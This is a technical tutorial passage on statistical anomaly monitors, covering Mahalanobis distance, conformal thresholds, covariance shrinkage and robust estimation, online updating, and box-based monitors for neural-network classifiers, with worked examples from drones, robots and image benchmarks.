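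Le Lan and Dinh (2020) object in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that a distribution alone does not determine which readings an engineer should call normal, because infinitely many regions contain 95 per cent of it. Transforming the data with a reversible non-linear function changes both density and typicality. A suitable function can spread the readings evenly over a box, where every point has the same density and a typicality test accepts them all. Choosing whether to record a vibration level or its logarithm is therefore a judgement about what counts as unusual, and more data will not settle it.

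### Several operating modes

A Gaussian has a single peak, but many machines have several normal states. Suppose a robot's gripper is nearly always open or closed, and its position signal forms two equal clusters centred at −3 and +3, each Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The overall mean is 0 and the overall variance is 10, of which 1 comes from the spread within each cluster and 9 from the squared distance between each cluster's centre and the mean.

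If the gripper jams halfway, its position and D are both 0. At the centre of either cluster, D is 3/√10 ≈ 0.95, so by this measure the jammed gripper looks more normal than a fully open one. The density gives the opposite ranking. It is about 0.199 at a cluster's centre, almost all of it from that cluster, and about 0.0044 at the midpoint, 45 times lower.

The outer limits are also too wide. The one-signal threshold of 6.63 for D² corresponds to a position of ±8.15, more than five standard deviations beyond the centre of the nearer cluster, so a gripper forced open to +7 would not trigger an alarm.

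The usual solution is to fit a separate mean and covariance matrix to each cluster and use the smallest distance. The jammed gripper is then 3 standard deviations from both clusters and the forced gripper is 4 from the nearer one, so both exceed the 99 per cent threshold of 2.58. Kamoi and Kobayashi's distance to the nearest category mean works this way.

Taking the smallest distance can miss a machine that is in the wrong mode. A gripper that closes when commanded to open is at distance 0 from the "closed" cluster. If the monitor can read the command, it should measure only the distance to the commanded mode, which is 6 in this example. Lin and colleagues use separate reference data for take-off, steady flight and landing, which allows the same kind of comparison.

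Using a separate distance for each cluster also makes the measure less sensitive to frequency. The centre of a cluster gets a distance of 0 whether the machine spends half its time there or one minute a year. If rare modes should count as unusual, the engineer can use the density of the whole mixture, which weights each cluster by its share of the readings.

### Thresholds from held-out data

The chi-squared threshold is correct only if the readings are Gaussian and the mean and covariance matrix are accurate. Real data often have more extreme values than Gaussian data. For one set of propulsion data, discussed later, the chi-squared thresholds were too low.

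The alternative is to keep some normal readings out of the fitting, calculate their distances and choose a threshold that only 1 per cent of them exceed. *Conformal calibration* makes this precise. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, compare each new reading with n held-out ones. Written for distances, their formula is

p = (1 + number of held-out readings with a distance at least as large) / (n + 1)

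The monitor raises an alarm when p is 0.01 or less. If the new reading is normal, its distance is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 distances, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 per cent, whatever the distribution of the distances. With 99 held-out readings, the new one must be farther out than all of them to raise an alarm. With fewer than 99, the alarm can never sound because p is always above 0.01.

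The argument requires the readings to be *exchangeable*: shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. The guarantee also holds only on average over all the held-out sets an engineer might have collected. Bates and colleagues warn that an "unlucky" set can give a false alarm rate that stays too high for as long as the monitor uses it. With 99 independent readings, the chance that the true rate exceeds 2 per cent is 0.98^99, or about 13.5 per cent. With 999, the chance is about half a per cent. Bates and colleagues also offer a stricter guarantee that holds with high probability for the particular set in use, though a monitor that uses it can detect fewer outliers.

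Exchangeability is a serious problem for machines, because readings taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical. Ward and colleagues therefore reduced each run of their robot to one number, the highest value of its smoothed score, and calibrated on whole runs. The runs may be exchangeable even when the readings within them are not. This method leaves a much smaller sample, and they set each threshold from seven normal runs and tested it on seven others. They aimed to accept 85 per cent of normal runs. Over 32 random splits, their main score accepted 87.9 per cent on average, but with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. A 1 per cent false alarm rate per run would need at least 99 calibration runs.

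A single threshold for the whole run can also be too crude, because normal scores rise and fall during a task. *ReAP* (2026), which describes a monitor for robot failures, sets thresholds from held-out successful runs and lets them vary with elapsed time, the share of the run completed or the stage of the task. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses a threshold that varies over time to limit the share of successful runs with any false alarm. This limit again holds only if the calibration runs and later runs are exchangeable. Worn parts, a new operator or a different season can break that condition.

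Held-out data seem the better default for setting the threshold on most machines, since the engineer usually has plenty of normal recordings and little reason to believe they are Gaussian. The chi-squared threshold is still a useful check, because if the two differ greatly, the data are probably not Gaussian, or the estimated mean and covariance are poor.

### Alarm load

Suppose a real fault occurs once in 100 hours of flight. The drone in the earlier example runs ten checks a second with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, which produces 360 false alarms an hour. The operator therefore gets 36,000 false alarms for each real fault.

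Reducing false alarms to one an hour requires a rate of 1 in 36,000 readings. For 100 Gaussian signals, that raises the threshold for D² from 135.8 to about 168. The conformal formula would need at least 35,999 held-out readings. An hour of flight supplies that many, but readings so close together contain far less information than the same number of independent ones. The chi-squared formula needs no such sample, but it assumes the data are Gaussian far out in the tail, where this is hardest to check.

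Checking less often reduces the number of false alarms proportionally. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) uses a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 on data recorded every ten seconds, or about one false alarm every three hours. However, a drone may not be able to wait ten seconds between checks.

Another option is to require several alarms in a row. If checks were independent and each had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, three in a row would have a probability of one in a million and would occur about once every 28 hours. But a gust of wind that lasts a second can push ten readings in a row over the threshold. The 360 false alarms might then arrive as 36 bursts of ten, and every burst would still trigger an alarm under a three-in-a-row rule.

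An engineer may instead want to limit the chance of any false alarm during a flight. Valentin explains that K independent tests, each with a false alarm rate of α, produce at least one false alarm with probability 1 − (1 − α)^K, which is about 40 per cent for ten tests at 5 per cent. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted chance by K, which keeps the overall chance within the limit even if the tests are dependent. For a 1 per cent limit over an hour's flight with ten checks a second, each check could have a false alarm rate of only 1 in 3.6 million. This is stricter than necessary when neighbouring readings are nearly identical. Calibrating on the highest score of each run, as Ward and colleagues did, avoids this problem if there are enough runs.

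High thresholds make small, lasting changes hard to detect. Zamzmi and colleagues recommend a *cumulative sum* chart for these, which adds up the amounts by which successive scores exceed their normal level, so that even a small change eventually raises an alarm if it lasts. They tested their monitoring methods on a simulated stream of 100 chest X-rays a day, in which the share of images of the wrong kind rose from at most 1 per cent to between 3 and 5 per cent. They detected the change within two days, with few false alarms.

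## Learning the mean and covariance from reference data

The engineer has to estimate the mean vector and the covariance matrix from a limited recording, although the distances and thresholds so far treat both as known. Errors in the covariance matrix are especially harmful because the distance uses its inverse, which gives the most weight to the directions in which the data vary least.

### The fitting procedure

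The engineer first chooses the signals and records them during normal operation. For their paper machine, Tonini and colleagues had 217 signals, recorded every second for about 19 hours. They focused on one product, which left 119 signals, and used only data from periods that experts had judged free of anomalies. The recording must cover the full range of normal conditions, including changes in temperature and humidity, or the monitor will flag ordinary conditions as faults.

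The data may also need cleaning. Tonini and colleagues wanted to detect faults that last for minutes, so they tried replacing each reading with the median of ten successive readings, which removes brief sensor noise. The monitor must then apply the same filter to live readings.

For n readings x₁ to xₙ, the estimates are

μ̂ = (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n

S = [(x₁ − μ̂)(x₁ − μ̂)ᵀ + … + (xₙ − μ̂)(xₙ − μ̂)ᵀ]/(n − 1)

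The software can usually calculate the squared distance faster and more accurately from the Cholesky factor C of S than from the inverse of S. It computes C once, then solves Cu = x − μ̂ for each new reading x and adds up the squares of the entries of u. With 1,000 signals, this takes about half a million multiplications per reading. If the factorisation fails, some signals are redundant or the recording is too short.

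Finally, the engineer calculates D for normal recordings left out of the fit. The engineer cannot detect a poor fit from the reference readings, because their average D² is always close to the number of signals. If the average for the held-out readings is much higher, the reference recording was too short or the conditions have changed.

### How many readings are enough

A covariance matrix for d signals contains d(d + 1)/2 separate numbers: 6 for three signals, 5,050 for 100 and 500,500 for 1,000. The matrix S estimated from n readings has an inverse only if there are more readings than signals. The n deviations from the mean add up to zero, so they span at most n − 1 directions, and S has zero variance in any direction perpendicular to these.

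The distance can become useless even while the covariance matrix still has an inverse. Pires and Branco (2019), in *High dimensionality*, prove that with n reference readings and at least n − 1 signals, every reference reading has the same distance, (n − 1)/√n, unless the data contain redundancies. With three signals, the five drone readings had squared distances of 2 or 2.67. Adding any fourth signal that is not redundant makes all five squared distances 3.2, so no reading stands out, however strange it is.

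Pires and Branco also tested five outlier-detection methods on simulated data modelled on 62 tissue samples with 2,000 gene measurements each. The simulated data were Gaussian within each group, and each method should have flagged about one of the 40 tumour samples. The median number flagged ranged from 2 to 17 across methods. With only five measurements per sample, four of the methods came closer to the expected number.

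With more readings than signals, the inverse exists but still exaggerates distances. For independent Gaussian readings, the average D² of a new normal reading is

d(n + 1)(n − 1) / (n(n − d − 2))

With 100 signals, the average should be about 100, and the 99 per cent threshold is 135.8:

| Reference readings | Average D² of new normal readings |
|---|---|
| 200 | 204 |
| 500 | 126 |
| 1,000 | 111 |
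| 10,000 | 101 |

A monitor fitted to 200 readings would flag about 97 per cent of normal readings at that threshold. With ten readings per signal, the error is still 11 per cent.

In *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022) studied this problem for neural networks whose internal layers have up to 2,048 features, with roughly 1,000 to 5,000 examples per category. They first simulated 5,000 readings of 2,000 uncorrelated signals. D is about 45 for these reference readings, but the formula above gives about 58 for new normal readings. They concluded that the monitor could recognise unfamiliar data only at distances above 62. With 20,000 readings, this limit fell to 50.

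They also simulated unfamiliar data whose mean was 8 standard deviations from the normal mean. With 5,000 reference readings, the distance could not separate these data from new normal readings, but 50,000 improved the separation. More data has a limited benefit because, even with a perfect covariance matrix, the shift raises the average D² only from 2,000 to 2,064, an increase of about one standard deviation.

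On real pictures, they compared four distances to the nearest category mean. One network had 2,048 features and 5,000 training pictures in each of ten categories. The other had 1,664 features and 500 pictures in each of 100 categories, too few for a separate covariance matrix per category to have an inverse. The scores are again the percentage chance that an unfamiliar picture ranks as more unusual than a familiar one:

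| Training categories | Unfamiliar pictures | Euclidean | Variances only | Shared covariance | Separate covariances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | House numbers | 93.0 | 86.6 | 91.1 | 89.3 |
| 10 | Other objects | 87.4 | 86.3 | 78.2 | 85.9 |
| 100 | House numbers | 75.2 | 85.9 | 81.8 | 81.3 |
| 100 | Other objects | 73.3 | 69.8 | 65.7 | 69.4 |

Euclidean distance beat the distance with separate covariances in three of the four comparisons. Sharing one covariance matrix across categories provides more data to estimate it, but assumes that all categories have the same shape. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025) likewise reports that a model with only variances beat one with a shared covariance matrix on unfamiliar data close to the training data, regardless of the number of features.

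Correlations can still be worth estimating. When Maciejewski and colleagues ran another simulation in which half of the 2,000 normal signals were correlated but none of the unfamiliar ones were, their measure of separation rose from 95 to 1,278. An engineer with many signals should therefore test the simpler distances on the same data before choosing the full Mahalanobis distance.

### Repairing the covariance matrix

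Take the two wheels again, now with a correlation of exactly 1, so that the variance is 2 along the axis on which they agree and 0 along the other. The usual remedies treat a disagreement very differently:

| Remedy | Formula for D² | (2, 2) | (2, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-inverse | sum of yᵢ²/λᵢ over axes with λᵢ > 0 | 4 | 0 |
| First k principal components (here k = 1) | y₁²/λ₁ + … + yₖ²/λₖ | 4 | 0 |
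| Variances only | z₁² + z₂² + … | 8 | 8 |
| Constant ε on the diagonal (here 0.01) | sum of yᵢ²/(λᵢ + ε) | 3.98 | 800 |
| Shrinkage with weight w (here 0.1) | sum of yᵢ²/((1 − w)λᵢ + wm) | 4.2 | 80 |

Here yᵢ is the deviation along axis i, λᵢ is the sample variance along it, and m is the average variance of the signals.

**Adding a constant.** Replacing S with S + εI, where I is the identity matrix, adds ε to the variance along every axis. The result is the covariance matrix the data would have if every signal carried extra independent noise with variance ε, so the variance of the sensor noise is a sensible starting value for ε. If ε is too small, trivial differences produce large distances. At ε = 0.0001, the reading (0.1, −0.1) has a D² of 200, compared with 2 at ε = 0.01. As ε approaches zero, D² for any such disagreement grows without limit, approaching the infinite distance described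 earlier.

**Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage.** Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, replace S with

(1 − w)S + wmI

Sample variances along the principal axes are too spread out, with the largest too large and the smallest too small. For example, if 100 uncorrelated signals all have a true variance of 1, 200 readings produce sample variances from about 0.09 to 2.9 along these axes. The narrowest axes then receive about 12 times their proper weight in the squared Mahalanobis distance. Shrinkage reduces the spread by pulling all the variances towards their average.

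The best weight is w = E/(E + A), where E is the expected squared error of S and A is the squared difference between the true covariance matrix and mI. Neither E nor A is known, but Ledoit and Wolf estimate the weight from the data. A weight of 0.3 reduces the expected squared error by 30 per cent. As the recording gets longer, E and w shrink towards zero. Ledoit and Wolf (2020) later made a more flexible, non-linear form of shrinkage practical for 10,000 or more signals.

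The effects of shrinkage and of adding a constant to the diagonal both depend on the signals' units. The drone's average variance is about 3,334, nearly all of it from motor speed in rpm. Even a shrinkage weight of 0.01 would add about 33 to the current's variance of 0.25. A current ten standard deviations from its mean would then barely affect D. Dividing every signal by its standard deviation first avoids this.

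*Time Series Classification by Class-Specific Mahalanobis Distance Measures* (2010) points out that shrinking the covariance matrix produces a true metric, but using its pseudo-inverse does not, because two different points can then be at distance zero.

Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, measured the effect on a language model that sorts requests to a chatbot. The monitor had to detect requests of an unfamiliar kind from 768 features, with five examples of each familiar kind. Each row below is a different collection of requests:

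| Examples for the covariance matrix | Pseudo-inverse | Variances only | Shrinkage, w = 0.1 | Ledoit–Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 71.4 | 94.8 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| 25 | 76.6 | 90.5 | 90.2 | 90.2 |
| 60 | 85.1 | 93.9 | 94.4 | 94.3 |
| 750 | 94.3 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 94.8 |

With 15 examples, the pseudo-inverse can measure deviations in at most 14 of the 768 directions. Using the variances alone worked almost as well as shrinkage, so most of the improvement seems to come from checking every direction, not from the correlations. In another test on the collection in the third row, Talur and colleagues used the same model but estimated the covariance matrix from about 30,000 examples instead of 60. The score rose from 85.0 to 98.9, and most of the gain came from the first 400 examples.

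Keeping only some of the principal components can make the calculation much smaller. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) describes keeping 99.5 per cent of the variance, which removed up to 90 per cent of the dimensions. Process engineers often compensate for the loss with a second score, the squared length of the discarded part of the deviation.

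The principal components with the least variance often help to detect faults, but they are not always the most sensitive. *Which principal components are most sensitive to distributional changes?* (2019) finds that, for two signals, the component with the larger variance is more sensitive if one signal's variance falls and the correlation between the signals is not too close to 1.

For a machine whose sensors check one another, shrinkage or a diagonal constant on standardised signals seems a safer default than the pseudo-inverse.

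### Faults in the reference data

Faulty readings in the reference data pull the mean towards themselves and inflate the covariance matrix, so similar faults look less unusual later. Statisticians call this *masking*. If a share p of the reference readings are identical faulty readings, their squared distance cannot exceed (1 − p)/p, however extreme they are.

With one signal and a 99 per cent threshold of 6.63, a fault that fills more than about 13 per cent of the recording therefore goes undetected. With 100 signals and a threshold of 135.8, the limit is 0.73 per cent, or 26 seconds in an hour of flight. A stuck sensor can produce nearly identical faulty readings, which are easier to mask than readings that differ from one another.

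Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw (2017) show masking in measurements of 13 constituents of 59 Italian wines in *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions*. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance flagged none, while a robust version clearly separated seven from the rest. When only malic acid and the amino acid proline were analysed, a few outliers produced a correlation of −0.37, whereas the robust estimate was 0.10. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) illustrates the same problem in neural networks, where outliers in the training data can reduce the distance to unfamiliar inputs.

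The robust version uses the *minimum covariance determinant* (MCD). It looks for the h readings, at least half of the total, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, so that they form the most compact cloud. The estimates are the mean of those readings and their rescaled covariance matrix.

Checking every possible subset would take far too long, so the usual algorithm, FastMCD, starts from many small random subsets. For each one, it calculates the Mahalanobis distances of all readings, keeps the h closest and recalculates the mean and covariance from them. This step never increases the determinant of the covariance. After two steps, the algorithm keeps only the ten candidates with the smallest determinants and repeats the step on each until its determinant stops falling. A final *reweighting* step re-estimates the mean and covariance from all readings within a chi-squared cutoff.

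With h just over half the readings, the method can withstand faults in almost half the data, but its estimates are less precise than the ordinary ones when the data are clean. With two signals, the unweighted variance estimates are only 6 per cent as efficient, so they need about 17 times as many readings for the same precision. Reweighting raises the efficiency to 45.5 per cent with two signals, and from 20.5 to 82 per cent with ten.

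Li and Jin (2026), in *Data-Adaptive Subset-Size Selection for Minimum Covariance Determinant Estimation*, show that the choice of subset size h still matters after reweighting. On measurements of 100 counterfeit banknotes, the two usual choices of h, 53 and 75, led to final sets of 79 and 82 notes. Li and Jin's rule increases h gradually and tracks the distance of the nearest excluded reading. This distance can rise while the subset takes in normal readings and fall once it starts to include a separate group of outliers. The rule stops at the first lasting peak, which gave a final set of 85 notes.

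MCD also needs plenty of data. Hubert and colleagues state that there must be more than two readings per signal and recommend more than five. In the simulations of Maciejewski and colleagues, MCD increased the gap between reference readings and new normal ones more than the ordinary estimate did, even with more than five readings per signal. A regularised version minimises the determinant of

ρT + (1 − ρ)S_H

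where S_H is the covariance matrix of the subset, T is an invertible target matrix such as the identity, and ρ is a weight between 0 and 1. It works even with fewer readings than signals, and Hubert and colleagues report good results in simulations with 1,000 signals.

With machine data, MCD can also treat a normal but less common operating mode as contamination. If a drone hovers for 70 per cent of the recording and climbs for the rest, MCD may fit only the hovering, and the monitor will then flag every climb. The engineer should separate the modes first and inspect the readings MCD rejects.

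### Readings close together in time

The sample sizes above are for independent readings, and a machine's successive readings are not independent. Burda and Jarosz (2021), in *Cleaning large-dimensional covariance matrices for correlated samples*, give an approximate effective number of readings:

n_eff = n(1 − e^(−1/τ))

Here τ is the time over which correlations fade, counted in readings. If they fade over two seconds on a drone that reports ten times a second, τ is 20, and an hour of flight is equivalent to about 1,760 independent readings. With 100 signals, that is fewer than 18 independent readings per signal, compared with a raw count of 360. Smoothing the signals reduces the effective number further.

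Correlation over time also causes Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage to shrink too little. Bartz and Müller show in *Covariance shrinkage for autocorrelated data* that the standard formula then underestimates the error of S. They corrected the formula and tested it on brain signals from 80 people who imagined making movements. With ten training trials, the corrected formula gave more accurate classification than the standard one for about 78 per cent of the people.

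Burda and Jarosz simulated 500 signals and 1,000 readings with correlations that faded over three readings. A standard non-linear shrinkage formula left 53 per cent of the squared error of S. Adjusting the number of readings in the formula to 426, to suit the data, reduced this to 33 per cent. A formula that modelled the correlations over time reduced it to 12 per cent.

The split between reference and held-out data also has to account for when the readings were taken. If the engineer assigns individual readings to the two sets at random, many held-out readings will have near-copies in the reference data, and the fit will look better than it is. Burda and Jarosz instead test each estimate on the period that follows the one used to fit it. For a drone, holding out whole flights is better still.

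### Updating the estimates during operation

A machine's normal behaviour changes as parts wear and seasons pass, so a monitor with fixed estimates may raise more and more false alarms. An online monitor updates its estimates after each reading. One common method gives the new reading a small weight g:

new mean = (1 − g)μ + gx

new covariance = (1 − g)Σ + g(x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ

Seldon's documentation for Alibi Detect, a software library for finding outliers, describes a detector that updates its mean and covariance as it scores data. It starts without any data, so its early results are poor. A setting limits how many past readings count, which keeps the detector responsive to change. Every request for a score updates the estimates, even when the user is only choosing a threshold, so testing the detector on faulty data also includes those faults in its mean and covariance.

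Online updating can hide a slow fault. Suppose a bearing's temperature rises by one of its original standard deviations per hour, and the monitor gives each reading a weight of 1/36,000, which corresponds to a memory of about an hour. The running mean lags the temperature by about one standard deviation, and the drift doubles the estimated variance. D therefore settles at about 0.7, which is not unusual. With fixed estimates, it would reach about 10 after ten hours.

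A detector can also stop flagging a sudden fault. With 100 signals and a one-hour moving window, the masking limit implies that a constant fault stops triggering the alarm within 26 seconds. The Alibi Detect detector can reduce this effect by clipping extreme values before they enter the estimates. Clipping does not keep slow drift out of the estimates, because each reading is close to the current mean and passes unchanged.

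A safer arrangement is to keep the original estimates alongside the updated ones and raise a separate alarm when the updated mean moves too far from the original. The engineer can then inspect the machine and decide whether to add the new behaviour to the reference data.

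## The largest deviation in any single signal

Much of the difficulty in fitting a Mahalanobis monitor comes from the covariance matrix, and some monitors do without one. They divide each signal's deviation by a scale for that signal and keep only the largest result. This *maximum-deviation form* is

max over i of |xᵢ − cᵢ| / rᵢ

where xᵢ is the reading of signal i, cᵢ is the centre of its reference data and rᵢ is its scale. Suppose the drone from the five-reading record has a motor speed of 5,250 rpm, a current of 10 amperes and a tilt of 4 degrees. The deviations are 2.5, 0 and 1 standard deviations, so the maximum deviation is 2.5. The calculation also identifies motor speed as the signal to inspect.

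The formula requires a scale for measuring deviations and a rule for combining signals. The scale here is the standard deviation, but it could instead be half the range between the lowest and highest recorded values. The rule is to take the maximum, whereas the Mahalanobis distance adds up squared deviations after allowing for correlations. Because the maximum ignores correlations, the low-current reading with a D² of 9.17 has a maximum deviation of only 1. Comparing a range-based monitor with the Mahalanobis distance changes both the scale and the rule, so the comparison cannot show which change caused any difference in results.

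### Box monitors

A box monitor stores the lowest and highest recorded values of each signal and accepts a reading if every signal lies within its bounds. For the five drone readings, the bounds are 4,900 to 5,100 rpm, 9.5 to 10.5 amperes and 2 to 4 degrees.

In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) built a monitor of this kind for image classifiers. A classifier must assign every picture to one of the categories it has learned, even if the picture shows something else, and its confidence score is a poor indicator of such errors. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) gave 10,000 pictures of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits. The network assigned about 4,000 of them to a digit with a probability above 0.95.

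The monitor therefore treats each neuron in the layers close to the output as a signal. For each category, it clusters the neuron values from the training pictures and stores a box around each cluster. At runtime, it accepts the network's answer if the neuron values fall inside any box for the predicted category. Otherwise it outputs "do not know".

This monitor never rejects a picture from its own reference data. It stores two numbers per signal for each box, no matter how long the recording is. New reference data can only widen a box.

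Checking each signal against its recorded range can still reject new normal readings. If the readings are exchangeable and never tie, a new reading falls outside the range of n recorded values with probability 2/(n + 1), by the ranking argument used in conformal calibration. With 1,000 recorded readings, that probability is 0.2 per cent for one signal, but with 100 independent signals, about 18 per cent of normal readings fall outside the range of at least one signal.

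Enlarging the boxes reduces these false alarms. Henzinger and colleagues enlarged the boxes for traffic signs by 10 per cent because they had fewer than 1,000 training pictures of each kind of sign. In a test on handwritten digits, with a network trained on five of the ten digits, enlarging the boxes by 9 per cent removed all false alarms.

A box can also contain large regions with no reference data. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) gives an example with five points in two dimensions. Splitting the points into two clusters, each with its own box, instead of using a single box reduces the area that the monitor accepts from 0.72 to 0.09. The monitor also stores boxes for cases that the network got wrong, and it reports uncertainty when a new input falls inside boxes of both kinds.

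The corners of a box are particularly likely to be empty. A box for d signals has 2^d corners, or about 10^30 for 100 signals, so even a recording of a million readings leaves nearly all of them empty. For the two correlated wheels, one empty corner is where the first is fast and the second slow. In *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2022) searched for corners far from any training data and fed the corresponding neuron values into the rest of the network. The monitor would have accepted these values, but the network was overconfident on them. They then retrained the later layers to give low confidence at such corners.

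Another remedy is to cut off the corners. Henzinger and colleagues tried *octagons*, which also put bounds on the sum and difference of every pair of signals. An octagon can reject the mismatched wheels because their speeds differ too much. But the number of bounds grows with the square of the number of signals, and octagons took 121 seconds in a test where boxes took 2. Boxes on four layers detected more unfamiliar digits than octagons on one layer and raised fewer false alarms, though this comparison favored the boxes because they used more layers.

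### From a box to a distance

A plain box monitor does not measure how far outside the box a reading lies. One way to do so is to calculate how much the box would have to grow, in equal proportion on every side, to reach the reading. If signal i has midpoint mᵢ and half-width hᵢ, a box enlarged t times contains the reading when |xᵢ − mᵢ| ≤ t hᵢ for every signal. The smallest such t is

max over i of |xᵢ − mᵢ| / hᵢ

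which is the maximum-deviation form with half the range as its scale. Enlarging every box by 9 per cent is therefore the same as raising the alarm threshold from 1 to 1.09.

Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger (2021), in *Into the Unknown*, developed a monitor based on a similar distance, and Kueffner, Lukina and colleagues (2023) extended the work in a longer paper with the same main title. It works as follows:

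1. Read the neuron values in one hidden layer for every labelled training picture.
2. Transform these values with principal component analysis, which rotates them to the principal axes and can drop some of the axes.
3. Divide each category into clusters with *k-means*, an algorithm that groups points around their nearest mean.
4. For each cluster, store the centre and the radius of its bounding box along every axis.
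5. For a new picture, calculate the maximum deviation from each cluster of the category the network chose, and keep the smallest result.
6. If the result is above 1, raise an alarm and ask a person for the correct label.
7. If the person confirms too many false alarms, recalculate the cluster centres and raise the threshold for that category.

The rotation in step 2 makes the maximum more sensitive to correlations. For the two wheels, the largest deviation is 2 standard deviations at both (2, 2) and (2, −2). After the rotation, it is 2.05 at (2, 2) and 8.94 at (2, −2), which equals D in both cases because each point lies on an axis. At points off the axes, the maximum is smaller than D because it counts the deviation along only one axis. Dropping the narrow axis would remove the added sensitivity to correlations.

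In step 7, the monitor changes the threshold only when its *precision*, the share of alarms that are correct, has fallen below a chosen level, which was 0.9 in the experiments. The new threshold is

old threshold + (distance − old threshold) × s*/s

where s is the number of labelled examples of the category so far and s* is the number the system requires before it learns a new category. If s is twice s*, a false alarm at a distance of 1.4 raises the threshold from 1 to 1.2. The adjustment shrinks as examples accumulate, so that a single outlier has less effect. The rule never lowers the threshold, so an incorrect label from the person can permanently weaken the monitor for that category.

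If a signal never varied within a cluster, its radius is zero and the formula divides by zero. Wu and colleagues found that zero-width intervals often occur after clustering. The engineer can avoid the problem by setting a minimum radius.

### Range or standard deviation

The range depends only on the lowest and highest readings, not on how often values occurred. Suppose a signal has 999 readings near 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and one reading of 10. A new reading of 9 lies inside the recorded range, so a box monitor accepts it. But the mean of all 1,000 readings is 0.01 and their standard deviation is 0.59, so the new reading is about 15 standard deviations from the mean.

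If 100 of the 1,000 readings had been 10, the mean would be 1 and the standard deviation about 3.04. A reading of 9 would then be only 2.6 standard deviations from the mean. The range would be unchanged.

The better scale depends on what caused the reading of 10. A range that includes this reading will accept similar ones later, which is correct if it came from a rare but normal manoeuvre, such as an emergency stop, but wrong if it came from a sensor glitch. A single faulty reading is enough to widen a range, whereas the one-signal Mahalanobis threshold fails to detect a constant fault only when the fault fills more than about 13 per cent of a recording. Engineers who use ranges should therefore inspect the most extreme readings before fitting the monitor.

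The range also widens as the recording gets longer, whereas the standard deviation settles at a fixed value. For Gaussian readings, half the range averages about 2.5 standard deviations after 100 readings and about 4.9 after a million. A reading 4 standard deviations from the mean would usually be outside the first range and inside the second, although the machine's normal behaviour is the same.

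The same 1,000 readings show why the choice of centre matters. If the lowest reading is −1.5, the midpoint of the range is 4.25 and half the range is 5.75. Measured from the midpoint, a reading of 9 has a distance of 0.83, and any distance above 1 means that the reading is outside the box. But k-means uses the mean as a cluster's centre. If all the readings formed one cluster and its radius were half the range, the distances would be:

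| Reading | Inside the recorded range? | Distance from midpoint | Distance from mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | No | 1.61 | 0.87 |
| 9 | Yes | 0.83 | 1.56 |
| 10 | Yes | 1.00 | 1.74 |

If deviations were measured from the mean, the monitor would accept −5, which is far below anything on record, and reject 10, which is in the reference data. A deviation above 1 therefore means "outside the box" only if the centre is the midpoint. A monitor centred on the mean is not guaranteed to accept all its reference data, but it partly accounts for how often values occur, because the mean lies closer to the more common ones.

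The usual limit of three standard deviations gives a false alarm rate of 0.27 per cent if the data are Gaussian. For an arbitrary distribution, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that the rate is at most 1/3², or about 11 per cent. The tutorial by Cheng and colleagues recommends this more cautious figure when nobody has checked the distribution. Using Chebyshev's inequality to guarantee a false alarm rate of 1 per cent for one signal would require a limit of ten standard deviations, which would miss many faults. Setting the threshold from held-out data, as with the Mahalanobis distance, is usually better.

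### Experiments with unfamiliar categories

Lukina and colleagues tested their monitor on five collections of images. They trained each network on about half of the categories, then showed it a stream of images from all the categories. When a monitor raised an alarm, the system obtained the correct label, and it retrained the network once it had enough examples of a new category. They limited the number of labels to 5 per cent of the collection, or 10 per cent for letters and digits.

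They compared four monitors: the maximum deviation, a plain box monitor, an alarm when the network's confidence fell below 0.9, and random alarms. The figures below are the average precision over five runs:

| Collection | Maximum deviation | Plain box | Low confidence | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
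| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR10) | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| Letters and digits (EMNIST) | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.39 |

The random monitor's scores are high because about half of the pictures were unfamiliar at the start. The maximum deviation had the highest precision on every collection except the traffic signs. Kueffner and colleagues attribute that exception to the similarity of the signs, because once the system had learned most of them, the remaining ones could lie close to a known category.

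These results do not show how much of the improvement came from the distance itself, because only the maximum-deviation monitor could adjust its threshold after false alarms. In a separate test on the handwritten digits, the adjustable threshold and the principal component analysis both improved that monitor's precision, and the starting threshold also affected it. Precision also does not count missed detections. On the letters and digits, the system learned only 42 of the 47 categories with the maximum-deviation monitor, but all 47 with each of the others, including random alarms.

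Kueffner and colleagues then adapted the network to the monitor by adding the maximum deviation to the quantity minimised in training, which encouraged the network to group pictures of the same category more closely. When they repeated the experiment, precision rose by only 0.01 on digits and clothing and stayed at 0.67 on traffic signs, but the number of traffic signs learned rose from 37 to 42 out of 43. In separate tests with a fixed monitor, the monitor usually detected more unfamiliar pictures with the retrained networks, but sometimes also raised more false alarms.

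Neither paper uses Mahalanobis distance as a monitor. Both mention it only when discussing earlier work and describe their own distance as more lightweight. They tried Euclidean distance but found it unsuitable because neurons differ in scale.

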